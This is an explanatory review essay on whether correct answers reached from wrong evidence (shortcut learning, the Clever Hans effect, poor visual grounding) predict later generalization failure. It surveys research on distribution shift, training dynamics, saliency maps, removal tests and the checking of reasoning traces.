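# Do Right Answers from Wrong Evidence Predict Later Generalization Failure?

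## What counts as a right answer from wrong evidence

An AI system can give a correct answer for a bad reason. An image classifier may label a photograph "cow" because of the grass, a language model may reach the right number through an invalid step, and a software agent may correctly name the fault in a system it never inspected. A test that scores only final answers counts all of these as successes. Any trouble comes later, when conditions change and the bad reason stops producing correct answers. The question is whether such answers, found before a system goes into use, predict where it will fail afterwards.

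The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in the early 1900s by Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher. Von Osten presented him as able to add, read and keep track of the calendar, tapping out his answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst described the tests that settled the question. In one, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and Hans had to add the two. Neither man knew the other's number, so nobody present knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, but 29 of 31 when the men repeated the tests knowing the answers.

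Hans was reading the questioner. Questioners leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and he began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unintentionally jerked their heads up a tiny amount, and he stopped. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when large blinders blocked his view. Pfungst could also mislead Hans. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent over until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14.

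Hans gave correct answers without anyone cheating. He might have continued to do so for years if his questioners had always known the answer and stood in plain view. How he failed depended on what happened to the questioner's signal. He could not find the answer without it, and a misleading signal led him to the specific wrong answer Pfungst had chosen.

### Four kinds of answer

An answer is grounded when it depends on the evidence that determines the correct answer. Sorting answers by both grounding and correctness gives four categories. Reich and Schultz (2024) use these categories in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* for visual question answering, where a system answers a written question about an image, such as "What colour is the banana?" The categories also fit other tasks.

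| | Right evidence | Wrong, irrelevant or missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The banana is yellow; the system uses the fruit in the picture and answers "yellow" | The banana is yellow; the system answers "yellow" because bananas usually are |
| **Wrong answer** | The banana is a greenish yellow; the system uses the fruit and answers "green" | The banana is green; the system answers "yellow" because bananas usually are |

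The top right cell holds the ungrounded correct answers. Researchers call these "bad grounding, correct", "false positive", "lucky guess" and "right for the wrong reasons", among other names. The worry is that the system behaves identically in both right-hand cells, and only the banana has changed.

Accuracy is the percentage of answers that are right, so it adds up the top row:

accuracy = grounded correct answers + ungrounded correct answers

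A model's accuracy doesn't show how many of its correct answers are grounded. One model that Reich and Schultz tested answered 70% of questions correctly. By their measure, 20 of those percentage points were grounded and 50 were not. A hypothetical model with 60 grounded points and 10 ungrounded ones would have the same accuracy. The ungrounded share, meaning the percentage of *correct* answers that are ungrounded, would be about 71% for the real model and 14% for the hypothetical one. (Some researchers divide by all questions instead, which would turn the 71% into 50%.) Outcome-only evaluation, which scores a system by its final answer or end state alone, cannot distinguish the two models. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that two models can behave identically while one computes soundly and the other relies on a brittle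 rule of thumb.

The bottom left cell covers wrong answers based on the right evidence. A system can use the correct evidence and still misread it. In *TRACE* (2026), which tested models on questions about sound recordings, roughly two thirds or more of the wrong answers were based on the right part of the recording. Sometimes the marking is at fault. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, note that many questions have several acceptable answers, so a system may look at the right figure, answer "boy", and be marked wrong because the answer key has "man". Reich and Schultz therefore treat grounding and reasoning as separate requirements and count an answer as properly earned only if it meets both.

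### What the evidence is

For a question about an image, the evidence is the part of the image that determines the answer. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers a counting question correctly but miscounts the objects in its reasoning trace, the intermediate steps it writes before the answer. When the researchers edit the image so that a different answer becomes correct, the model repeats its old answer. The model apparently did not get that answer by accurately counting the objects in the image.

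In mathematics the evidence is a valid derivation. A student who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. Striking out the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, but the correct value is 1/2. The first answer alone does not reveal the faulty method, so one has to read the working or change the numbers to find it.

An agent is a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, and its evidence is what it observed along the way. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) describes a case in which a company's dashboard reports daily revenue of $124 million, with no error message, when the true figure is $127 million. The cause is several steps upstream, in a table that supplies the previous day's exchange rates. Two agents name that table, and both get full marks for the answer. One inspected the exchange rates and the payments and followed the chain from there to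 the dashboard, while the other read the dashboard figure and a log, and guessed.

A model can also give the right answer when the text doesn't contain enough evidence for it. *EviDial* (2026) reports a case from depression prediction in which three language models agreed on 42 correct labels, but the text contained enough evidence for only 8 of them.

Grounding is usually a matter of degree, though these examples make it look like a yes-or-no matter. Kwok and colleagues call a correct diagnosis unsupported when the agent inspected less than half of the accepted chain of evidence. That threshold is reasonable, but it is a judgment call. They also point out that their score records what the agent inspected, and that an agent can open a table without its answer depending on the contents. Grounding requires that dependence, which is harder to observe than inspection.

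### Cues, shortcuts and shifts

A cue is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the test data but does not make it right, such as the questioner's head movement or the grass around the cow. A shortcut is a way of answering that relies on a cue instead of the intended evidence. Finding cues in a data set, even many of them, does not establish that a particular model uses a shortcut, because the model may ignore them. The title of *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* (2026) expresses roughly the same point.

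*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the usual reference for shortcuts in machine learning. Geirhos and colleagues brought together failures that had been described under separate names, including dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, and argued that they were largely one problem. Their simplest demonstration is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the link between shape and position was broken, because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape.

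At least three rules would have solved the original task: going by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three give the same answers on pictures from the original source, so no number of such pictures can reveal which rule a network follows. Finding out requires a distribution shift, a change between the data a system was trained or tested on and the data it is given later. An ordinary test draws its examples from the same source as the training data (researchers call this "i.i.d." or "in-distribution"), while a shifted test changes some regularity of that source ("o.o.d.", for "out-of-distribution"). Moving the stars around exposes the position rule, and resizing them would expose the pixel-counting rule.

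Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that does well on ordinary tests and fails on shifted ones, so failure is part of the definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) gives a more formal version with a similar property. It splits a system's input into a core part and a spurious part. In the training data, the spurious part carries information about the correct output beyond what the core part supplies, but in deployment it carries none. So nobody can call a feature spurious in this sense without knowing what deployment will look like.

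Both definitions work well for describing failures that have already happened. They are awkward for asking whether wrong evidence *predicts* failure, because they partly assume the answer. If a shortcut is by definition something that breaks, no experiment is needed to show that shortcuts break. Defining a shortcut by what the answer depends on now, as above, leaves open whether it will fail later. After the shift, the cue may vanish, reverse, or carry on as before. Existing shifted tests suggest that the last of these is common. Reich and Schultz argue that an ideal shifted test would have no ungrounded correct answers, but the tests they examined had many.

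The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) says that researchers mostly use "shortcut", "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans behavior" informally, so two papers with the same term in their titles may measure different things.

### Three claims about later failure

Someone who says that ungrounded correct answers predict failure could mean any of the following:

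1. An ungrounded correct answer forecasts failure on that same example once somebody alters it.
2. It forecasts failure on that kind of input after a distribution shift.
3. Models that have more of these answers lose more accuracy after a shift than models that have fewer.

The claim about single examples is the one that matters to a person deciding whether to rely on a particular answer. The example of the struck-out sixes fits this claim, because the method fails when the fraction changes. *ReverseMath* (2026) comes close to testing the claim by pairing each mathematical problem with a reversed version and finding problems that models solve only in the original form. But the claim also requires a sign in the original solution that something was wrong with it.

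The claim about kinds of input is weaker. It requires only that questions like the banana one, which the system has been answering from habit, go wrong more often when the habit stops producing right answers, even if the banana question itself does not fail. Someone could use this to decide which inputs to send to a human. Reich and colleagues' comparison of well-grounded and badly grounded questions concerns this claim.

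Anyone choosing between two systems needs the claim about models. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) argue for a version of it in *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They measure how well eight models' reasoning steps match what is in the video or scene, and compare this with how much of their performance the models keep on shifted tests.

Evidence for one of these three claims does not necessarily support the others. In a made-up example, two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, but 40 of model A's correct answers are ungrounded, compared with 10 of model B's. After a shift, A loses 20 of its correct answers and B loses 5, as the claim about models predicts. But if A's losses are 10 grounded and 10 ungrounded answers, it has lost a quarter of each group, so knowing that an answer was ungrounded would not have helped predict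 whether it would survive. This could easily happen if better training made B both better grounded and more robust to the shift, with neither causing the other. Conversely, if every model has about the same share of ungrounded answers, that share cannot rank the models, even if being ungrounded is a good predictor of which answers each model will lose.

### Forecast and association

A flag counts as a forecast only if it uses nothing from the shifted test. When the flag is raised matters less, since researchers often have the ordinary and shifted tests available at the same time. Pfungst noticed that Hans, as far as anyone could tell, never looked at the objects he was supposed to be counting, and that he tried hard to keep the questioner in view. Anyone who had written that down before the blinders went on could have predicted their effect.

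Much of the evidence is weaker than this. Reich and colleagues measured grounding separately in the ordinary and shifted tests, and found that errors rose more steeply after the shift among badly grounded questions. This association is consistent with bad grounding causing the errors, but there are other possible explanations. For example, an object may be so small or well hidden that the system both overlooks it and gets the question wrong, in which case the difficulty of the picture explains both the poor grounding and the error. A developer also could not use this measurement to decide whether to release a system without the shifted data, which they may not have at that point.

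An association can also arise because one observation is counted twice. In the tests that Zhu and colleagues ran, if a model repeats its answer after the picture is edited, that answer did not depend on the changed evidence. The model also got at least one of the two pictures wrong, since their correct answers differ. Counting the repeated answer as both the warning and the failure would make the prediction come true every time. The miscount in their example is a different kind of sign because it was in the reasoning trace before the picture was edited.

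## Why wrong evidence should sometimes lead to later failure, and when it should not

Some simple arithmetic explains why ungrounded correct answers might forecast failure. Suppose a system answers a share w of its inputs by following a cue, and the cue gives the right answer with probability c. The system answers all other inputs from the intended evidence and gets those right with probability k. Then

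accuracy = wc + (1 − w)k

Now conditions change, and the cue gives the right answer with a lower probability, c′. If the evidence is as easy to use as before, the second term stays the same, and subtracting the new accuracy from the old one leaves

loss = w(c − c′)

The loss depends on how often the system follows the cue and how far the cue's reliability falls. Someone could in principle measure the first before release, but not the second, which depends on conditions after release.

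Take two systems that face the same cue, which is right 95% of the time, and that both get 90% right when they use the evidence. The cue-heavy system follows the cue on 40% of inputs and the cue-light system on 10%. On an ordinary test the cue-heavy system scores 92% and the cue-light system 90.5%, so anyone going by test scores would pick the cue-heavy one. If a shift then turns the cue into a coin toss (c′ = 0.5), the cue-heavy system drops to 74% and the cue-light one only to 86%. The ungrounded share would have given the difference away. Out of every 100 answers, the cue-heavy system gets 92 right, and 38 of those come from the cue, which is 41%. For the cue-light system the figure is about 10%. (Real measurements of grounding contain errors, which would blur this gap.)

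The forecast is weaker for single answers, even with a perfect detector. The detector would flag the cue-heavy system's 38 ungrounded correct answers, and about 19 of them would still be right by luck after the shift. It would catch every correct answer that the system later gets wrong, but about half of its flags would be false alarms.

The worse system scores better on the ordinary test because c is larger than k. Each extra input that a system answers from the cue instead of the evidence changes its expected score by c − k, so training for accuracy pushes the system towards the cue when the cue is more reliable than the evidence on the training data.

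Tanaka and colleagues found a real case like this. Their models predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better at finding the lowest point of an unknown function. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the scale unevenly doesn't affect them if the order stays the same. A model that used all available descriptions of the function, including scale-dependent ones, scored an R² of 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on stretched versions of them. (R² is the share of variation that a model's predictions account for, and 1 is perfect.) A model that used only descriptions unaffected by stretching scored 0.45 on both. Someone who chose the model with the higher original score would therefore have chosen the worse one for stretched problems.

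### Where the forecast fails

In the example so far, the cue fails and the evidence holds up. Other shifts are possible, and they treat the same two systems quite differently:

| Conditions | Cue right | Evidence-based answers right | Cue-heavy system | Cue-light system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 95% | 90% | 92% | 90.5% |
| Cue becomes a coin toss | 50% | 90% | 74% | 86% |
| Cue reverses | 5% | 90% | 56% | 81.5% |
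| Cue holds, evidence becomes harder to use | 95% | 60% | 74% | 63.5% |

If the cue keeps working, neither system loses accuracy, and the one that relies more on the cue is the better choice. It remains more accurate until the cue's reliability drops below 90%, which is how often each system is right when it answers from the evidence.

This may happen often in published shifted tests. On many of them, models with higher ordinary accuracy also have higher shifted accuracy, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". If harmful shortcuts were common, the ranking should flip more often. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the tests are at fault because they don't change the cues in a way that hurts models relying on them. For a test to expose such reliance, according to a 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain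 Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the link between cue and answer has to reverse or become much noisier. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) gives a simple example with coloured handwritten digits. Standard training methods kept high accuracy where colour still went with the right answer, but did poorly where that link was reversed.

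A test can also contain both situations at once. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds or thousands of models per data set, then searched the shifted examples for a subset on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays from a source the models had not trained on, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000.

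A search for negative correlations may find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues picked the images with one group of models and computed the correlations with another. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so general difficulty doesn't seem to explain the negative correlations either. The size of the effect varied a lot. For models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on 3,929 sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation had 250 sketches. The search also requires the results of the shifted test, so it can't forecast them, and it doesn't identify the cue.

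Their result did not hold for vision-language models, which handle both images and text and were tested without further training. The correlations for these models stayed positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of robustness. The models may have seen all of the images in training or none of them, and in either case it is unclear which tests count as ordinary and which as shifted.

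The last row of the table reverses the forecast. Suppose a new camera blurs photographs so badly that the cows are hard to make out, while the grass still looks like grass. Both systems get worse, but the one that mostly looks at the cow loses 27 points and the one that often looks at the grass loses 18. The full formula has a term for each kind of damage:

loss = w(c − c′) + (1 − w)(k − k′)

where k′ is the new accuracy of answers based on the evidence. A low ungrounded share protects against changes in the cue and gives no protection against changes in the evidence.

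The model also assumes that each answer comes from one source, but a real system may use both the cue and the evidence. Suppose the cue-heavy system follows the cue when there is one and otherwise uses the evidence. If a shift removes the cue, the system's accuracy falls from 92% to 90%, provided it can use the evidence equally well on those inputs. If a shift makes the cue misleading instead, the system suffers the full loss. Another system might use both but follow the evidence whenever they conflict, in which case neither shift would do much harm. So to predict a failure, one has to know what a system does when the cue is missing or wrong, as well as whether it responds to the cue.

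People can also be wrong about which evidence is irrelevant. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) discusses a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink can carry real diagnostic information even though it isn't part of the lesion, because the doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph doesn't show. Relying on it becomes a problem if the classifier is meant to help with the diagnosis before anyone has drawn a mark. In a clinic where doctors always marked lesions first, ignoring the ink might make the classifier worse.

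Tanaka and colleagues faced a similar difficulty. Some optimisation algorithms use the values themselves, not just their order. Stretching the scale can change which algorithm wins when these are included, so a model that does badly afterwards may have failed to adjust to a real change. They therefore treat a drop in performance as proof of a shortcut only for algorithms that use order alone.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

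When the cue and the evidence point to the same answer, as in the example of the stars and moons, that answer can't show which one a system used. Only inputs where the two point to different answers can show this, and ordinary tests may contain very few of them. If a cue is right on 99% of images, a test of 1,000 images has about ten where it is wrong, so a system that uses only the cue scores about 99%.

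The overall score may not help either. If c equals k in the formula above, accuracy equals k whatever the value of w, so a system that always follows the cue scores the same as one that never does. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could produce many different systems that do about equally well on ordinary tests. They contrast this with structural conflict, where the cue adds accuracy that the evidence can't supply, as the ink may have done, so the best-scoring system has to use it. When a procedure is underspecified, a well-grounded system would score just as well as the others, but nothing ensures that training produces it.

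They illustrate the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how many days a person stays infectious. In a made-up example, a β of 0.3 with ten infectious days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with two infectious days. Early case counts would fit both epidemics equally well, but at the peak about 30% of the population is infectious in the first and about 5% in the second.

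Their genetic example is closer to the problem of cues. People inherit many genetic variants together, so a variant that affects a trait and a neighbour that has no effect can predict the trait almost equally well. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice among such near-duplicates, using data from a mostly British population. All of them did about equally well on other people from that population. On a "non-British" group their performance varied far more, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both tests put the predictors in the same order, and 0 that the orders are unrelated.)

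The same thing happens without any deliberate choice. D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights, among other things. The 50 copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated versions. Other shifts had milder effects. On photographs of objects in more varied settings, for example, the spread was only about twice that of the ordinary test.

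Pixelation damages the evidence as well as any cues, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the copies differed in their use of shortcuts. An experiment with language models comes closer to showing this. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them were right between 96.0% and 96.5% of the time. The researchers then tested the copies on sentences in which the wording settles the answer but the gender usually associated with a profession offers a cue. The correlation between a copy's preferences and the actual percentage of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and it was almost unrelated to the copy's accuracy.

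That is encouraging for the forecast, because a measure of reliance on a cue can detect differences that accuracy misses. But the experiment uses the special sentences both to measure reliance and as the shifted test, so it doesn't establish that reliance measured in one place predicts failure in another.

### When training produces a shortcut

The arithmetic starts from a given w. Separate theoretical work examines why training produces systems that follow cues, especially when the evidence would have been enough. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features of the input. They showed that ordinary training can make these classifiers use a cue even on easy tasks, and traced this to two imbalances, one geometric and one statistical, that the cue creates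 in the training data.

More recent results concern neural networks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which a network learns the cue faster than the intended feature at the start of training:

βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

Here βˢ is the strength of the cue, βᶜ is the strength of the intended feature, and α is how often the cue agrees with the right answer. A cue that agrees half the time is useless, so the left side is zero. At 75% agreement, the cue must be more than twice as strong as the intended feature to be learned first. At 95%, it needs to be only about 11% stronger. The proof treats the network as nearly linear around its starting weights, though the paper also tests the idea on deeper networks. A network that learns the cue first may still learn the intended feature later.

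In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a small two-layer network whose inputs are strings of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The right answer depends on whether the first two numbers match (exclusive or, or XOR), and neither number helps on its own. The third number is the cue, which agrees with the right answer in all but a share λ of the examples. The network begins to learn both XOR and the cue early in training, but the cue has a large head start. Once the network can use the cue to answer most examples correctly and confidently, those examples produce hardly any error. Since error drives learning, progress on XOR almost stops. For large d, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the cue holds and 0% where it fails, although the same amount of training would have been enough to learn XOR without the cue.

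This is a very strong link between wrong evidence and later failure, but it depends on the exceptions being extremely rare. The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer (faster than 1/log d). When the share of exceptions stays constant, they keep producing errors, so the network relies less on the cue and can learn XOR. In simulations with enough exceptions, the network eventually got both kinds of example right. It still retained some trace of the cue, so a test for the cue inside the network would have wrongly predicted failure.

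LaBonte and Muthukumar also work out, for an idealised single neuron, how long XOR takes to overtake the cue. For reasonably small starting weights, their formula gives a time between four and five times as long with 1% exceptions as with 10%. Two networks trained on the same data might therefore depend on the cue to different degrees just because one trained longer.

Networks usually learn from small random batches of examples instead of from the whole data set at once. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that training in batches can end in complete reliance on the cue. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that training in batches favours the intended feature, and that training on the whole data set favours the cue. They treat the training examples as players in a game, where each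 example pushes the network towards either the cue or the intended feature. More examples switch to whichever push reduces error more, and the randomness of small batches helps them switch away from the cue.

The two results may be compatible. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof requires very large batches, which average away much of the randomness that matters for Li and colleagues' result. The proof also requires almost no exceptions to the usual pattern, whereas 10% of the images in Li and colleagues' coloured-digit experiments had the "wrong" colour.

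Those experiments give the batch result some support. Accuracy was 98.06% with small batches and 97.10% with the whole data set, but this was on an ordinary test, where colour and digit mostly agree. Better evidence is that smaller batches reduced a measure of bias that compares images on which colour and digit conflict. However, the definition behind that measure doesn't distinguish wrong evidence from right evidence badly used. Li and colleagues prove that whenever a perfectly reliable feature exists and a model's accuracy is below 100%, some shortcut feature must exist as well, so a model that looks at the right part of a picture and misreads it also counts as having a shortcut.

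Their proof also assumes that separate groups of neurons handle the cue and the intended feature. This looked roughly true in their own small network. Of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer, three served to recognise the digit and one the colour. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw a similar division in their simulations. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found a less clear division in deep vision networks. Every part of the network contributed to shortcut learning, with the early layers mostly encoding the cue and the later layers mostly losing the intended feature. If a shift removes the cue, a network with a separate, working group of neurons for the intended feature can still use that feature, but a network whose later layers have lost it may not be able to.

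## How researchers tell that the evidence was wrong

The arithmetic so far has assumed a detector that picks out exactly the correct answers that came from the cue. In practice, a researcher can map which parts of the input a model responds to, remove some of those parts, edit the cue or the evidence, or read the model's written reasoning. All of these methods can miss ungrounded answers and flag grounded ones, and these errors carry over into any forecast based on the results.

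### Maps of what the model responds to

For image classifiers, the usual first step is a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the picture. The simplest kind uses gradients. The researcher runs the picture through the network, takes the score for the predicted class, and works out how much that score would change if each pixel changed slightly:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image and S is the score. If the grass is highlighted but the cow isn't, the answer "cow" doesn't seem to be based on the cow.

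A gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes. If the network's score for an answer is already near its maximum, slight changes to the grass may not affect it, and the grass then stays dark on the map even if removing it would change the answer. Integrated gradients, one variant, addresses this by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Another variant, Grad-CAM, uses the network's last image-processing layer instead of the pixels. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while working backwards through the network.

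Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the network. In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the map each time. In another they shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map of what a network has learned should change a lot in both tests. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed when the weights became random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained network. Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had become random, but the map no longer matched the original in which pixels counted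 for the answer and which against it.

Whether a saliency method passes a sanity check also depends on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed the modified test.

Attention weights are a ready-made but misleading guide to which words a language model relied on. They set how much the model draws on each word when it combines information across a text. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) suggests that they mislead because, by the time the model applies them, its internal representation of each word already contains information from the surrounding words. A high weight on "film" may therefore reflect information the model picked up from "dreadful" nearby.

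### Removing parts of the input

A heatmap becomes more useful when somebody turns it into a prediction that could fail. If the grass matters, covering it should change the answer. DeYoung and colleagues use two standard scores for removal tests of this kind:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Here r is the selected part of the input, and m is the probability the model assigns to its original answer. A high comprehensiveness score means the model needed r. Despite the name, a low sufficiency score means r was enough.

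DeYoung and colleagues define r as the words that an explanation method highlights, so the scores test the explanation. If r is instead the evidence a person has marked as relevant, the same formulas test grounding. Suppose a classifier gives "cow" a probability of 0.90 for a photograph, 0.80 with the cow covered up, and 0.35 with everything except the cow covered up. Comprehensiveness is 0.10 and sufficiency is 0.55, so the classifier relies little on the cow and gives "cow" a much lower probability when only the cow is visible.

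Deleting anything can lower a model's confidence, so these scores need a baseline. DeYoung and colleagues removed the top-ranked 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, averaged the results, and did the same with randomly ranked words. In a task that involved checking claims against source texts, removing the words with the most attention lowered the model's probability by 0.037, against 0.034 for random words. LIME, a method that estimates each word's importance from the model's answers to altered versions of the text, found words whose removal lowered it by 0.212. (LIME has something of a home advantage here, since it also works by altering the input.)

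On film reviews, attention matched the passages people had marked as relevant better than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect. But removing the words LIME picked out had a larger effect on the model's output. So an explanation can be plausible, meaning it looks right to a person, without being faithful to how the model reached its answer.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found a similar gap in image classifiers. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and planted cues such as a coloured square in the corner. Methods that explicitly trained the model to place its heatmap on the clothing raised a measure of how much of the map fell there by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. To measure more directly whether a model relied on the clothing or the cue, they tested it on each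 alone and subtracted its accuracy on the cue from its accuracy on the clothing. Reich and colleagues' grounding measure for questions about images also compares answers on full and reduced inputs.

In the crudest removal test, researchers delete the whole image. *PragMatch* (2026) cites work by Chi and colleagues in which vision-language models answered questions about diagrams better than chance without being shown the diagrams. Those models must have had some other source of correct answers, but they may still have used the diagrams when they had them.

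Removal tests have two weaknesses that are hard to fix. First, a photograph with a hole in it is unlike anything in ordinary use, so the model may fail because the picture is strange, and a cow-shaped hole still shows the shape of a cow. Second, evidence can be redundant. If the cow and the grass are each enough for the answer "cow", covering either one changes nothing, so both score low on comprehensiveness and do well on sufficiency. Removal never makes the cow and the grass support different answers, so it can't show which one the model would follow if they did.

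### Changing only the cue, or only the evidence

Researchers can create that conflict by editing the inputs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers to estimate age from hand X-rays, with a hospital tag pasted onto the images of children who had not reached puberty. To measure reliance on the tag, they took untagged images that a classifier had placed outside the pre-puberty group, added the tag, and measured what share moved into that group. They treated a classifier as reliant if more than 85% moved, and as clean if fewer than 10% did for every cue they tried.

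That score describes a classifier as a whole. To find out what evidence led to one correct answer, researchers have to edit that image. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, did this with chest X-rays to which they had added a tag, bright vertical lines or a dark slanting band as a cue. They compared the diagnosis with and without the cue, and kept only the images whose diagnosis changed.

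The reverse test changes the evidence and leaves the cue in place, as in Zhu and colleagues' edited pictures. A new answer is then harder to interpret than a repeated one, because the model may have reacted to traces of the editing.

These are probably the most convincing tests of dependence, but researchers have to suspect a cue before they can test it, for example by pasting in a tag. Much of the appeal of heatmaps is that they might reveal cues nobody had suspected.

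### Finding a cue that nobody has named

Adebayo and colleagues tested this hope in 2022, using their edited images to establish which classifiers really relied on a cue. When an image contained the tag, maps from reliant classifiers usually highlighted it, but so did maps from clean ones. For dog photographs, the researchers scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. Across four methods, maps from reliant classifiers scored 0.71 to 0.88 and maps from clean ones scored 0.73 to 0.81. With plain gradients, the clean classifiers' maps were the closer match. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on a blurred background.

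They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale of 1 to 5. When the classifier relied on a cue and nobody had warned the participants, the median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation. So the explanations may have made people a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among participants told about possible cues, the median fell to 2 with TCAV, a method that measures how much an answer depends on a concept the user chose in advance. It stayed at 3 with the other two methods.

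Sun and colleagues' results look more encouraging. Two methods, SHAP and Attri-Net, did well at highlighting the planted cue. SHAP, which estimates how much each patch of an image contributes to the answer, did very well with the tags but poorly with the bright lines. Attri-Net is a classifier that builds a map for each disease and makes its diagnosis from the map. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the classifier relied on the cue.

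The two studies tested different methods, which may explain part of the difference. Sun and colleagues also knew where the cue was and measured how much of it appeared among the most highlighted 10% of pixels, whereas Adebayo and colleagues' participants had to notice the cue and decide that it shouldn't matter. A map that highlights both the edge of a lung and a hospital tag helps only if the reader knows which one is medically relevant.

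Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares cue-reliant models with clean ones and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all, but a developer usually has no clean model to compare with. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, link each prediction to specific regions of training images and report that this exposes patch cues that ordinary maps miss. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained a series of classifiers with a coloured block on 0% to 100% of the training images, in steps of 10%, then checked whether explanations changed along with actual reliance on the block. For TCAV, the correlation was −0.42 on one data set and 0.27 on another, whereas a method that tracked reliance should have given the same sign on both.

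### Reading the working

Researchers can also check the model's reasoning trace, which seems more direct because the model writes down what it is supposedly relying on. They have to establish both that the steps are correct and that they produced the answer, because even correct steps may not have produced it.

Checking steps by hand is slow, so Rahman and colleagues automated it for images and video. A parser extracts the objects, actions and positions mentioned in each step, and object detectors and similar tools check whether these appear in the image or video. The program then labels the step supported, unsupported or unverifiable. Rahman and colleagues use the labels to calculate the grounding score, which they use to compare models. On 200 hand-checked steps, 91% of what the parser extracted was correct, and it found 84% of the objects, actions and positions in the steps. In a separate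 check of 120 steps, the automatic labels agreed with human ones 86% of the time. Using different detectors changed the grounding score by up to 8%.

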